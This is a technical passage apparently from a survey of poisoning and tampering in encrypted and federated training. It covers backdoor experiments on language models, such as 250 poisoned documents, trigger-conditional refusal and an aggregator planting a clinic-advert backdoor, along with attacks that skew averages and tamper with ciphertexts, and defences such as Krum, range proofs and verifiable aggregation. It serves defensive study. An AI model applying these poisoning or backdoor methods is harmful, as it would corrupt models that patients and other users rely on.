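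Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Larger models may not need more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example.

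When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

These experiments used no encryption and no federation, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor. The experiments still matter for encrypted training because a few hundred documents are hard to find in a large dataset even when the trainer can read it, and a server that holds only ciphertexts can't search for them.

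The figure of 250 doesn't carry over directly to federated learning. In Zhao's experiments, poisoning one client out of ten had almost no effect, although about 1 percent of all the data was poisoned. Averaging probably weakened the backdoor, which central training doesn't do. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs more poisoned examples when many of them fall into the same training step. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive steps. This might help explain why poison spread across all the clients worked so well in Zhao's experiments, but nobody seems to have tested the connection.

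### Signatures, secrecy and dilution

Cryptography does prevent some poisoning, such as attacks in which someone buys expired domains that an image dataset links to. The NSA guidance recommends that the people who compile such datasets publish a hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the picture does. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard pictures that no longer match their hashes. Digital signatures similarly reveal when someone without the signing key has changed stored data.

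Hashes and signatures don't protect against data that was poisoned before it was hashed or signed. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, at known times, so attackers can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the changes. According to the guidance, they could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way, and the snapshot would still match its hash. The recommended remedy is to take the pages in random order or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.

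Encryption can also make some attacks harder by hiding the model's weights and the rest of the training data, which attackers can use to calculate the most damaging examples. This helps little in ordinary federated learning, because every client receives the current model at the start of each round. A system like POSEIDON, which keeps the shared model encrypted, would make it harder for a client to tailor its update to the current weights. But attackers can often prepare poisoned examples on their own model and use them against another, according to NIST's taxonomy. The backdoors that Zhao's and Souly's teams studied didn't require the attacker to see the model or anyone else's data.

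A large federation dilutes the influence of clients that train normally on bad data, as Bagdasaryan's experiment with 400 participants and Zhao's with a single affected client both show. But a client that invents its update can offset this dilution by sending a larger value. If 999 of the 1,000 clients in a round send 0.1, the attacker can still move the average to 1.0 by sending 900.1.

A protocol can tell clients to keep their numbers within a certain range, but masking hides whether they do. In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, each masked number has a range large enough to hold the sum of all the updates. A dishonest client can use that whole range, which gives it as much influence as all the clients together would have if each sent the largest number allowed. Honest updates therefore dilute a poisoned one only if something enforces a limit on each update.

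### What official guidance recommends

The NSA guidance appeared on 22 May 2025, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). CISA wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Encryption is one of its ten general practices, which also include recording where data came from, using hashes and signatures, restricting access and regularly reassessing the risks.

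To counter poisoning, the guidance recommends that organisations check data before accepting it, search it for statistical anomalies and clean it before every training run. It suggests combining several different models so that the others can outvote one affected by poison. Organisations should also ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known poison. A developer collecting data from the web might trust a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many different sites.

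The agencies call filtering training data for large models a "best-effort endeavor" and warn that a record of where content came from doesn't show whether it is true. In May 2025, they also advised adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. That suggestion now looks weaker, because five months later Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked equally well against much larger amounts of clean text.

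For federated learning, NIST's taxonomy recommends combining updates using rules that exclude suspicious ones, but warns that determined attackers can get around these rules. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise for differential privacy both help somewhat, but usually reduce accuracy. The taxonomy also describes methods for tracing a discovered attack back to the training examples that caused it.

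Most of this advice assumes that the organisation training the model can read the data, or at least the updates. In a federation with secure aggregation, only the clients can read their own data, and one of them may be the attacker. The finished model can still be tested for backdoors once someone has decrypted it. However, most available tests were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and NIST expects them to have difficulty detecting triggers that are ordinary features of the input, such as a racing stripe on a car.

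## Checking updates that the server cannot read

A server that only adds up updates has no defence against a dishonest client, whether or not it can read them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed nonzero number and adds the results. The proof is short. Suppose the server computes

λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

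where V₁ to Vₙ are the updates and λ₁ to λₙ are the multipliers, and client n wants the result to be U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. The ten-client example in the previous section was a case of this. Every multiplier was 1/10 and the target was 1.0, so the formula gives (1.0 − 0.09) / 0.1 = 9.1. Weighting the clients by how much data they have only changes the multipliers. The server could set the attacker's multiplier to zero, but it would first have to know who the attacker is.

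Secure aggregation and additive encryption are practical because the server only adds, and the proof covers any such server. A rule that resists attackers has to compare values, sort them or measure distances, and those operations are slow on ciphertexts. For example, one comparison used six levels in the encrypted training step with clipping, while an addition uses none. The server can't do these operations at all on masked updates, because the masks cancel only in the full sum.

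However, the proof assumes that the attacker can send any number. If every update must stay within a limit, the server can still add the updates together, and the attacker can no longer choose the result. Designers have therefore tried to enforce limits on hidden updates and to apply robust rules to them with less computation.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust

A Byzantine participant is one that may do anything, and a Byzantine-robust rule is one that tolerates such participants. Suppose five clients send the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 90 for one weight, and the 90 comes from an attacker. The four honest values average 2.75, but all five average 20.2.

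| Rule | What the server does | Result | Operations on the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 3 | Comparisons |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest value for each weight, averages the rest | 3.33 | Sorting |
| Krum | Picks the whole update that lies closest to its neighbours | 2 | Distances between all pairs, comparisons |
| FLTrust | Weights each update by its agreement with a trusted one | 3, if the trusted update is 3 | Products with a known update, lengths |

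Krum comes from Blanchard and colleagues. With n clients, of which up to f are malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, which here means the two nearest. The update 2 has the lowest score, 1 + 1 = 2, while the attacker's 90 scores 85² + 87² = 14,794. The score leaves out distant updates because otherwise one attacker could move the centre of all the updates far away and another could submit an update at the new centre. Krum's guarantee requires n to be larger than 2f + 2.

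FLTrust requires the server to have its own small, clean dataset. The server trains on that data to get a trusted update, then scores each client's update by the cosine of the angle between it and the trusted one. An update pointing in the same direction scores 1, and one pointing in the opposite direction scores 0 instead of −1. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of the trusted one, then averages the updates using the scores as weights. In the example, the attacker's 90 shrinks to 3, and a value of −90 would have received a weight of 0.

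Unlike the median, Krum and the trimmed mean also require the number of malicious clients as an input, which, as Mármol Campos and colleagues point out, is hard to know in practice. According to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), the time to compute a median grows in proportion to the number of clients, while the time for Krum grows with the square of that number. For 1,000 clients, Krum computes 499,500 distances, each over all the model's weights.

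### When honest clients disagree

Krum throws away all updates but one, so practitioners usually prefer a variant called MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the best scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They measure a rule by how far its result can be from the honest average in the worst case, taking the squared distance and dividing it by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can push this ratio below

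f / (n − 2f)

An example with ten clients, two of them malicious, shows where this limit comes from. Eight clients send 0 and two send 1, and the server tries to estimate the average of the honest clients' values. If the two that sent 1 are the attackers, that average is 0. If they are honest hospitals with unusual patients and the attackers are among the other eight, the average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so to be right in the first it must also answer 0 in the second. Its squared error in the second case is 0.0625 and the variance of the honest values is 0.1875, a ratio of one third, or 2 / (10 − 4).

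With four attackers among the ten, the minimum rises to 2. The proven guarantees are much weaker. For two attackers in ten, the formulas from Bareilles and colleagues guarantee a ratio of at most about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum.

Because the ratio is relative to the variance, the actual error can be small if the honest clients have similar data and large if they don't. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum perform much worse when clients' data differ, because the natural differences between honest updates hide the malicious ones. This is the normal case, since federations usually form because their members have different data. Cryptography can't remove this limit, because it applies even when the server can read every update.

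### Proving that a hidden update is small

In the ten-client example, limiting each update to 0.5 prevents the attacker from sending 9.1. If it sends 0.5, the average is (0.9 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.14, close to the honest 0.1 and far from the attacker's target of 1.0. With 1,000 clients, the same limit would hold the average to 0.1004.

The attacker does better by sending −0.5, which lowers the average from 0.1 to 0.04, so the model learns less than half as fast in that round. Two such attackers among the ten would bring the average to −0.02, and training would go backwards. A tighter limit would help, but one below 0.1 would shrink or exclude the honest updates too.

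The server can't read the updates, so each client has to prove that its update is within the limit. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden value has a stated property and reveals nothing else about it. The client first publishes a commitment, a number that ties the client to the value without disclosing it. Anyone can combine the commitments to two values into a commitment to their sum.

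Suppose the client wants to prove that its hidden value, 5, lies between 0 and 7. It commits separately to the binary digits of 5, which are 1, 0 and 1. For each digit d, it proves that d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only when d is 0 or 1. The server then checks that the three commitments, combined as 4 × first + 2 × second + third, match the commitment to the value itself. Three binary digits can't represent anything above 7, so the value must be in range. To allow negative values, the client adds a fixed number to the value first. The client also has to prove that the committed value is the one inside its masked update, because otherwise it could prove that one number is in range and send a different one.

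RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN combine secure aggregation on a single server with proofs or similar checks. According to Kasyap and colleagues, RoFL and EIFFeL assume that the server follows the protocol, while ACORN also allows for a malicious server. The proofs are slow because an update contains so many numbers. The table gives Kasyap and colleagues' figures for RoFL and two multi-server systems, ELSA and their own PRoVEFL.

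| Weights in the model | RoFL | ELSA | PRoVEFL, size check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |
| 273,000 | 2,229 s | 7.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s | 18.1 s | 1.1 s |

At 818,000 weights, RoFL takes 79 minutes and generates 11.4 gigabytes of traffic. These figures come from a competing team's paper, which doesn't give the number of clients for this comparison. It also lists the same numbers for gigabytes as for seconds for ELSA's two larger models, so one column may contain a copying error. The gap between RoFL and the others is too large for these details to matter much.

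The limit can apply to each weight or to the total length of the update. If a million weights may each change by up to 0.01, an attacker who uses the full range on every weight can send an update with a total length of 10. Honest updates rarely use the full range on every weight, so a limit on the total length leaves the attacker less room. Proving that an update meets this limit takes more work, because the client has to show that the sum of the squared changes is small. The right limit also changes during training, since updates usually shrink as the model improves. Kasyap and colleagues criticise ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL for using the previous round's global update as the reference instead of the distribution of the current updates.

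### Two servers that must not collude

ELSA, from 2023, avoids most of the overhead of such proofs by using two servers. Each client splits its update into two shares that look random on their own, as in secure multi-party computation. The servers can then check the update's length together without either seeing the update. Herath and colleagues describe ELSA's checks as combining range proofs with cross-checking between the servers. ELSA tolerates one malicious server, but if the two collude, they can combine the shares and read every update.

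With 200 clients and 500,000 weights, Kasyap's team measured 38 seconds of work for each ELSA client and 31 seconds for each server. Each client sent 258 megabytes, although its update would take only 2 megabytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Each server sent 12.8 gigabytes. An organisation with a fast connection could manage this, but a phone that took part regularly would use a lot of data.

Like RoFL, ELSA checks only the size of an update. An update of normal size that points in a harmful direction passes.

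### Sums over small groups

If the server receives one sum per group of clients, instead of one sum for all of them, it can compare the groups. Suppose ten clients form five pairs. Four pairs have an average of 0.1, and the attacker's pair has an average of 4.6. The median is 0.1, so the server can flag the attacker's pair. Bareilles and colleagues list several methods of this type, such as median of means, among the ways to strengthen a robust rule. Comparing groups requires no proofs, and averaging within a group also evens out some of the differences between honest clients.

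However, each client is now hidden only among the members of its group. In a pair, either client can subtract its own update from the sum and pass the other's to the server. Larger groups hide their members better, but the median then withstands fewer attackers. If 1,000 clients form 100 groups of ten, the median of the groups withstands 49 attackers, even if each attacker spoils a different group. With ten groups of 100, it withstands only four.

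Herath's DSFL combines groups with two servers. In the paper's standard setting, ten clients form six overlapping groups of three, plus one group of all ten. One server measures the distance between each group's average and the overall average. A client's score is the sum of these distances over its groups, and the servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median. A client also loses a fixed amount of credit every round and regains some only if the servers select it. A client that runs out of credit must leave the federation.

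With ten clients, a round of DSFL took about two and a half times as long as plain averaging. Homomorphic encryption took 18 times as long as DSFL and sent 12 times as much data.

The overlapping groups weaken the secrecy because they let the server work out the differences between some clients' updates, even though, as Herath and colleagues correctly argue, it can't work out ten updates from seven sums. In the example grouping printed in the paper, one group consists of clients 1, 6 and 8, and another of clients 1, 6 and 9, so subtracting one sum from the other gives the exact difference between the updates of clients 8 and 9. If client 8 tells the server its own update, the server can work out client 9's as well. DSFL was designed to remove this same weakness from its predecessor, in which one dishonest client could help a server read another's update. Herath and colleagues also say in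 the abstract that DSFL no longer depends on the two servers not colluding, but they assume in their security analysis that the servers don't collude.

Its accuracy results are hard to trust too. With 20 percent malicious clients, DSFL reached 97.2 percent on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging reached 52.6 percent. The same table lists homomorphic encryption at 96.1 percent, but it computes the same average as plain averaging, so its accuracy should have fallen in the same way.

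### Robust rules on encrypted updates

PRoVEFL, from July 2026, computes the robust rules themselves on encrypted updates. Two or more servers each hold part of the decryption key, and Kasyap and colleagues say the updates stay secret as long as at least one server is honest.

The system is fast because it does the comparisons outside the encryption. The servers jointly create an encrypted random number, r, which none of them knows, and each client multiplies its update by r. For the trimmed mean, the servers subtract the encrypted updates from each other and decrypt only the differences. If r is 1,000 and two clients have the values 2 and 5, the servers see −3,000. They can tell from the minus sign which value is larger, which is all they need for sorting. For Krum, they decrypt squared differences, and for FLTrust, they decrypt the products of each update with the trusted one.

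A client needs only 0.18 seconds when the model has 100,000 weights and there are two servers. The traffic, measured in gigabytes, depends heavily on the rule.

| Clients | Size check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 5.9 | 26.2 |

Krum needs so much traffic because the servers have to compare every pair of clients. The last Krum figure is probably too low, since doubling the number of clients quadruples the number of pairs. With 100 clients, the servers needed more than 100 seconds per round for Krum and 161 for the trimmed mean. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, Krum would need about 1.3 terabytes per round for a model with ten million weights. FLTrust needs much less because the servers compare each client only with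 the trusted update, but somebody has to supply the clean data for that update.

In tests of PRoVEFL with up to 40 percent malicious clients, the model's accuracy stayed close to the 90 percent it reached without an attack. But one of the two attacks was a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show whether PRoVEFL blocked it.

PRoVEFL also reveals more than its security claims suggest. Krum's result is a single client's update, so everybody who receives the new model can read that update. Any system that computes Krum secretly would have this problem. MultiKrum avoids it by averaging several updates.

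The random multiplier r is another weakness because it leaves the ratios between values unchanged. A client who knows its own value could help a server calculate r by division. To prevent this, the servers add a small random amount to each masked value, but this amount has to be small enough to keep the values in the right order. Suppose r is 1,000 and a dishonest client with the value 5 sees 5,073. Dividing gives about 1,015, which is close to r. If another client's masked value is 2,046, dividing by 1,015 gives 2.02, and the true value is 2. The added randomness hides the exact multiplier, but an attacker can still estimate it closely enough to work out other clients' values.

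The commitments have a similar problem. Each client publishes one for every weight by raising a public number g to the power of the weight's value. A weight stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can recover it by trying them all. Kasyap and colleagues rely on the fact that nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent, but this holds only when the exponent is chosen at random from an enormous range. The usual remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each commitment, but the checks that use the commitments would then have to change. Until someone fixes this, PRoVEFL's timings show roughly how long robust rules take with several servers, but not how long they would take to run securely.

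### Inspecting a copy of the model

If checking each update takes too many resources, the clients can instead check the resulting model by occasionally decrypting a noisy copy of it, as Yıldırım and colleagues suggest. If the copy's accuracy on test data has suddenly dropped, the clients could return to an earlier version of the encrypted model.

Each inspection reveals a little about the training data. In a simulation with 100 clients and 500 rounds, the estimated privacy loss was 6.0 when the clients decrypted only the final model and 8.4 when they inspected the model after every round. Training without encryption on noisy updates gave a loss of 9.1. Inspecting less often lowered the loss. The team didn't run the encrypted training, because the privacy estimates required 4,000 training runs. They instead simulated the errors that CKKS and the polynomial approximations would cause, and found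 little effect on the model once training was well under way.

An inspection shows that something is wrong with the model, but not which client caused it. It can also miss a backdoor, since the clients don't know which trigger to test, and noise can hide small changes. Yıldırım and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, and mention anomaly detection only as future work. A malicious client could prevent the inspection, because decryption needs every client's part of the key. The method is better suited to finding honest mistakes, such as mislabelled hospital scans, than to catching an attacker.

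### Updates that pass every check

A valid proof shows that an update has an allowed form, for example that its length is below 0.5. It doesn't show that the client trained on real data, or that it trained at all. A client that trains normally on poisoned examples will usually produce an update of normal size, and its proof will be valid.

According to Shome and Eiers, attackers can also design their updates to look ordinary, and some even keep each update's distance from other clients' updates within the usual range. Li and colleagues describe an attack that combines noisy updates with falsified personal attributes, such as gender, in the training data. The attack is designed to make the model less accurate and less fair, and the existing defences they tested were not effective against it.

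Shome and Eiers argue that such attackers face a trade-off, because a small deviation is hard to detect but also does little harm. The ten-client example supports this for attacks on accuracy. If the attacker sends 0.5 in every round, the weight drifts upwards until the honest clients' training offsets the attack. When each of the nine sends about −0.056, the updates add up to zero and the drift stops, leaving the model slightly wrong.

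The argument is much weaker for backdoors. Honest clients have no examples with the attacker's trigger, so their training does little to counteract the backdoor. Shome and Eiers exclude backdoors from their study. Their defence is based on how each update changes under lossy compression. It had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. But the clients in those tests had similar data, and the defence requires a server that can read the updates.

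Stricter checks exclude more honest clients. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals may send updates that differ from the others as much as an attacker's would. Krum would rarely choose the hospital's update, and FLTrust would ignore it whenever it pointed away from the trusted update. Under DSFL's credit system, the hospital could lose its place in the federation. The model would then be worse for the patients whose data was hardest to find elsewhere. Encryption makes such mistakes harder to correct, because nobody can inspect the rejected update and see that it was harmless.

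Robust rules also fail if most clients are malicious, because the attackers then decide what looks normal. The system therefore needs a separate way to stop one person from registering thousands of fake clients, since the checks on updates don't do that.

### Size limits and a large number of honest clients

Many designers accept these gaps and rely on a size limit and a large number of honest participants. The main evidence comes from experiments on next-word prediction by Bagdasaryan's team. Attackers who could only poison their training data needed to control 50 times as many participants as those who could send any update. Much of the difference came from enlarging the updates, which a size limit prevents. If the limit forces attackers back to something like data poisoning, they need about 0.5 percent of the participants. For a keyboard used on a million phones, that would be 5,000 phones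 instead of 100.

Zhao's experiments with language models, in which a single affected client had almost no effect, point the same way.

In Herath's comparison, ELSA, which limits the size of updates, reached 97.0 percent on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent malicious clients. The limit can't explain this result. The attackers reversed the direction of their updates without enlarging them, so the updates would have passed a size limit. The result also comes from the same table as the implausible figure for homomorphic encryption.

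A size limit is therefore a reasonable choice for a large federation of phones, where an attacker would have to control thousands of devices and a robust rule like Krum would be far too slow. It also adds the least overhead of the checks that work on hidden updates. It protects a federation of ten hospitals much less, since two attackers within the limit were enough to reverse the training step in the example above. Small federations can run the slower rules, since ten clients have only 45 pairs to compare, but their members are also the most likely to have data that differ for good reasons. They may get more protection from knowing who the members are and being able to hold them responsible.

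## When the computing party tampers with the training

The checks in the previous section guard against dishonest clients. A dishonest server can do more harm, because it runs the training or combines the updates and then hands over the finished model. Most researchers who work on encrypted training exclude this danger by assuming an honest-but-curious server. Nicoletti and colleagues write that their cloud provider "follows the training protocol correctly but may attempt to infer information" from what it handles. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) describe Zama's method for fine-tuning a Llama model with the client's help at every layer, and say that encryption protects "the confidentiality of training data and gradients". Both statements are about what the server can read, but a client also needs to know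 whether the server did the work.

### Changing a number without reading it

In the toy scheme from earlier, with the secret 7 and a scale of 100, the hospital encrypted 2 as (123, 64). If the server adds 100 to the second component, the result is (123, 164). The hospital decrypts this by computing 164 − 861 = −697, which is 303 modulo 1000, and rounds to 3. The server has raised the hidden number by 1 without knowing the key or the original number.

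This works because b = a · s + 100 · m + e, so adding 100 to b has the same effect as adding 1 to m. Real ciphertexts have the same form. Frery and colleagues write theirs as B = A · S + E + ΔM, where the scale Δ is public, so anyone can add Δ to part of B and raise the number hidden there by 1. Other changes are just as easy:

| What the server does to (123, 64) | New ciphertext | The hospital decrypts |
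|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 to the second component | (123, 164) | 3 |
| Doubles both components | (246, 128) | 4 |
| Negates both components | (877, 936) | 8, which counts as −2 |
| Replaces the ciphertext | (0, 500) | 5 |

In the last row, the server has created a ciphertext for a number it chose. Once the server uses that ciphertext in a training step, nobody can tell from the resulting weights where the ciphertext came from.

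A server can therefore poison data it can't read. If the labels are 0 and 1, negating a label and adding 1 swaps the two. The hospital would soon notice if the server did this to every label, because the model would usually be wrong. A backdoor is much harder to notice. The server has to know which ciphertext or slot holds which pixel to run the network, so it can overwrite the corner pixels of some encrypted scans with white and replace their labels with a class of its choice. This is the patch attack from 2017, applied to encrypted images.

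A server might also cheat simply to save money. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning FELID's small language model for five passes costs about 620 dollars. A server that ran only one pass, or used a fifth of the data, would save around 500 dollars, and the hospital might well blame its own data for the poor accuracy.

### Why the security proof doesn't cover tampering

Nicoletti and colleagues base their guarantee on a standard property called security against chosen-plaintext attack, which cryptographers define as a game. The attacker picks two messages, say 2 and 3, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. It may encrypt as many other messages as it likes. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing. Changing a ciphertext doesn't help the attacker guess, so a scheme can be secure in this sense even if anyone can add 1 to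 an encrypted number.

In a stricter game, the attacker may also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it was given. No homomorphic scheme is secure in this game. The attacker adds 100 to the second component of its ciphertext, asks for the decryption of the result, and subtracts 1 to recover the original message. Better parameters can't fix this, because the server tampers with ciphertexts using the same operations it needs for training.

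Tampering can also endanger the secrecy of the data. Suppose the server knows that (123, 64) contains a 2, and can tell whether the hospital's decrypted result has changed, perhaps because the hospital complains about a broken model. If the server adds 46 to the second component, the hospital gets 249 and still rounds to 2. If it adds 47, the hospital gets 250 and rounds to 3. Because the result changes at 47, the server can infer that the noise was 3, subtract it and solve for the secret, 7. A real key consists of a thousand or more numbers, so the server would need to observe many such reactions. Security in the chosen-plaintext game doesn't rule out this attack, because the attacker in that game never learns anything about a decryption. A client that doesn't trust its server should therefore be careful about what it reveals after decrypting.

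### A backdoor planted by the aggregator

In federated learning the server usually holds the combined model in readable form, so it can tamper with the model without manipulating ciphertexts. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that coordinates several organisations as they fine-tune a language model to answer medical, legal or mental-health questions. The attack is meant to make the model recommend a particular clinic whenever a user asks for one, and behave normally otherwise. The server follows the protocol throughout training, then fine-tunes the final model on poisoned examples just before releasing it, because honest updates would probably weaken a backdoor planted any earlier.

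The server has none of the clients' data, and the choice of examples mattered a great deal. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. Another language model graded the answers.

| Examples the server used | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 | Advert appears when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest server) | 7.69 | – |
| Invented by a language model | 4.67 | 93% |
| A different public medical dataset | 5.75 | 32% |
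| The clients' real data | 7.47 | 95% |
| Reconstructed from the clients' updates | 7.41 | 95% |

For the last row, the server checked which tokens in the vocabulary fitted the gradients of the model's first layer, much as the DAGER attack does. It passed the resulting unordered words to an outside language model, which wrote plausible questions and answers around them, with and without the advert. The server needed only the clients' subject matter and vocabulary, which are much easier to recover than whole sentences. Using 5 percent of the updates was enough for a success rate of 90 to 100 percent. With 20 percent, the attack added about an hour and a half to the nine minutes that ordinary averaging took.

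Zhu and colleagues then tested whether secure aggregation would help. They gave the server only the combined gradients of four or six clients, and the advert still appeared in 98 to 100 percent of triggered answers. They simulated the protocol instead of running it, but the real protocol would have given the server the same sums. The attack may be harder in a large federation, because a sum over more text narrows down the vocabulary less.

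Even perfect secrecy wouldn't prevent this tampering. In another test, the clients added noise to their updates, which made the reconstructed examples much less like the real data. The noise also ruined the model's ordinary answers, but the advert still appeared at least 95 percent of the time. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the server can still change the model after they are summed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server might have simpler options, such as editing the model directly or altering users' prompts.

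The evidence is weaker for LoRA. Most people use matrices with 64 or fewer columns, but the team used 512 or 1,024 because smaller matrices trained badly in their setup. With 512 columns, the success rate on Llama fell to between 72 and 75 percent.

A simple defence for clients who run the model themselves is to train it a little more on their own data. The advert appeared in 80 percent of triggered answers after 20 further steps of five examples each, in 15 percent after 60 steps, and in 8 percent after 100. Clients can also check whether the server's final change to the model is larger than those of earlier rounds. The poisoned change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as usual, but an attacker who expected this check could keep it smaller. Neither defence helps members of the public who use the model through the server's website.

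### Proving that the aggregate is correct

A server can also be made to prove that it combined the updates properly. In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues built a system that does this for both the exclusion of suspicious updates and the averaging. Each client scales its update to a length of 1, publishes a commitment to every number in it on a public board, and sends the numbers themselves to the server. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference direction. It keeps the updates whose cosine with that direction reaches a public threshold and averages them at their original lengths. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs for all of these steps.

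The system avoids operations that are slow to prove, such as sorting, division and square roots. Suppose the cosine threshold is 0.9, the reference has a squared length of 25, and its inner product with a client's scaled update is 4.6. The cosine is 4.6 / √25 = 0.92. The server can prove that this meets the threshold without computing the cosine, by showing that 4.6 is not negative and that 4.6² = 21.16 is at least 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. The server multiplies each update by a hidden 1 to include it or a hidden 0 to exclude it, so outsiders don't learn which clients it rejected or how many. It also can't secretly omit a client, because whoever checks the proof includes every signed submission on the board.

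The restriction to simple operations had little effect on accuracy. Under six kinds of attack, none of them a backdoor, the models lost 2.7 percentage points on average. They lost 1.8 with the team's earlier defence, which has no proofs, and 2.8 with the median.

The team estimated the time for one round as follows:

| Weights | Clients | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
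| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The 147 seconds is probably too low, since ten times as many weights should take nearly ten times as much work. The commitments also take up space on the board, at roughly 29 bytes each, or 29 gigabytes per round for 1,000 clients with a million weights each.

These figures are reasonable for hospitals that train a small model over several weeks. They would also suit LoRA matrices like VeilTune's, which contain about 131,000 numbers. Checking a single round with 100 clients and all the weights of an eight-billion-weight model would take about eight days if the time grows in proportion.

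This system would expose the last-minute fine-tuning in Zhu's attack if users can confirm that the model they receive is the one in the proof. But the server reads every update, so it could still reconstruct the clients' data.

PRoVEFL, the system from the previous section that applies robust rules to encrypted updates, hides the updates from the servers and has the servers check each other's results against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops. Kasyap and colleagues tested PRoVEFL on models of 62,000 to 818,000 weights, but they report how many operations the checks require, not how long they take. With Krum, the number of operations must grow with the number of clients, because the protocol checks every pair of clients, although the paper says it doesn't depend on the number of clients. With 100 clients, two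 servers and 818,000 weights, each server would need about two billion pairings, a slow cryptographic operation. At a millisecond each, that would take a single processor core more than three weeks.

The checks also conflict with one of PRoVEFL's own protections. The servers add a small random amount to each masked value, but the checking equations as printed leave it out, so a correct result would fail the check.

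### Proving that the training is correct

A server that trains under homomorphic encryption could in principle prove that it performed every operation on the ciphertexts correctly. Such a proof is hard to produce because one encrypted multiplication involves thousands of operations on large numbers. In *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice* (2024), Thibault and Walter took just under 20 minutes on a large cloud server to prove that a single TFHE bootstrapping was done correctly. At that speed, proving the roughly 90,000 operations that trained the 87-weight network would take 3.4 years even if each contained only one bootstrapping, and each contains many.

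Proofs of ordinary training have reached larger networks, but whoever makes the proof must be able to read the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved training steps for an image network with 10 million weights. Each step covered 16 images, and took about 15 minutes to prove and a fraction of a second to check. At that rate, one pass through 60,000 images would take about 39 days to prove. Such a proof could help a company convince a regulator that it trained a model on a particular dataset. It wouldn't hide a hospital's scans from the server or show that the dataset was free of poisoned data.

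### Repeating the work

A much cheaper check is to pay two cloud companies to run the same encrypted training and compare the results. Calculations on ciphertexts add no randomness, so two honest servers that run the same program on the same ciphertexts should return identical results. This doubles the price, to about 1,240 dollars for the FELID run, and works for any network that one server can train under encryption. If the two companies collude, they can tamper with the training undetected, but they still can't read the data, unlike colluding servers in secure multi-party computation.

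For the smallest networks, the client can repeat the training on the unencrypted data and compare the weights, though a client that can do this has no reason to hire a server. With TFHE the weights should match exactly, so any difference would reveal tampering.

Spot checks make more sense for a longer run. The server commits to the encrypted weights after every step. The client then picks some steps at random, decrypts the weights before and after each one, and repeats those steps. This is better at catching a server that skips work on many steps than one that sabotages only a few. With 30 checks, the client would catch a server that cheated on a tenth of the steps about 96 percent of the time, but one that tampered with a single step out of a thousand only 3 percent of the time.

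Frery's method would allow a check that takes even less computation, because the server only multiplies hidden vectors by public matrices and the client decrypts every result. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the client's vector is (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39). Beforehand, the client secretly picks the random numbers 2 and 5 and combines the rows into 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (17, 24). When the server returns (17, 39), the client checks that 17 × 5 + 24 × 6 equals 2 × 17 + 5 × 39. Both are 229. If the server had returned (18, 39), the second sum would have been 231.

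For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, each side of the comparison takes about 2,000 multiplications, while the full product takes over four million. The method lets noise affect the last digits of each result, so the client would have to accept small differences and could miss very small changes. The client could check a model with a billion weights with almost no extra computation, although the fine-tuning itself would remain very slow.

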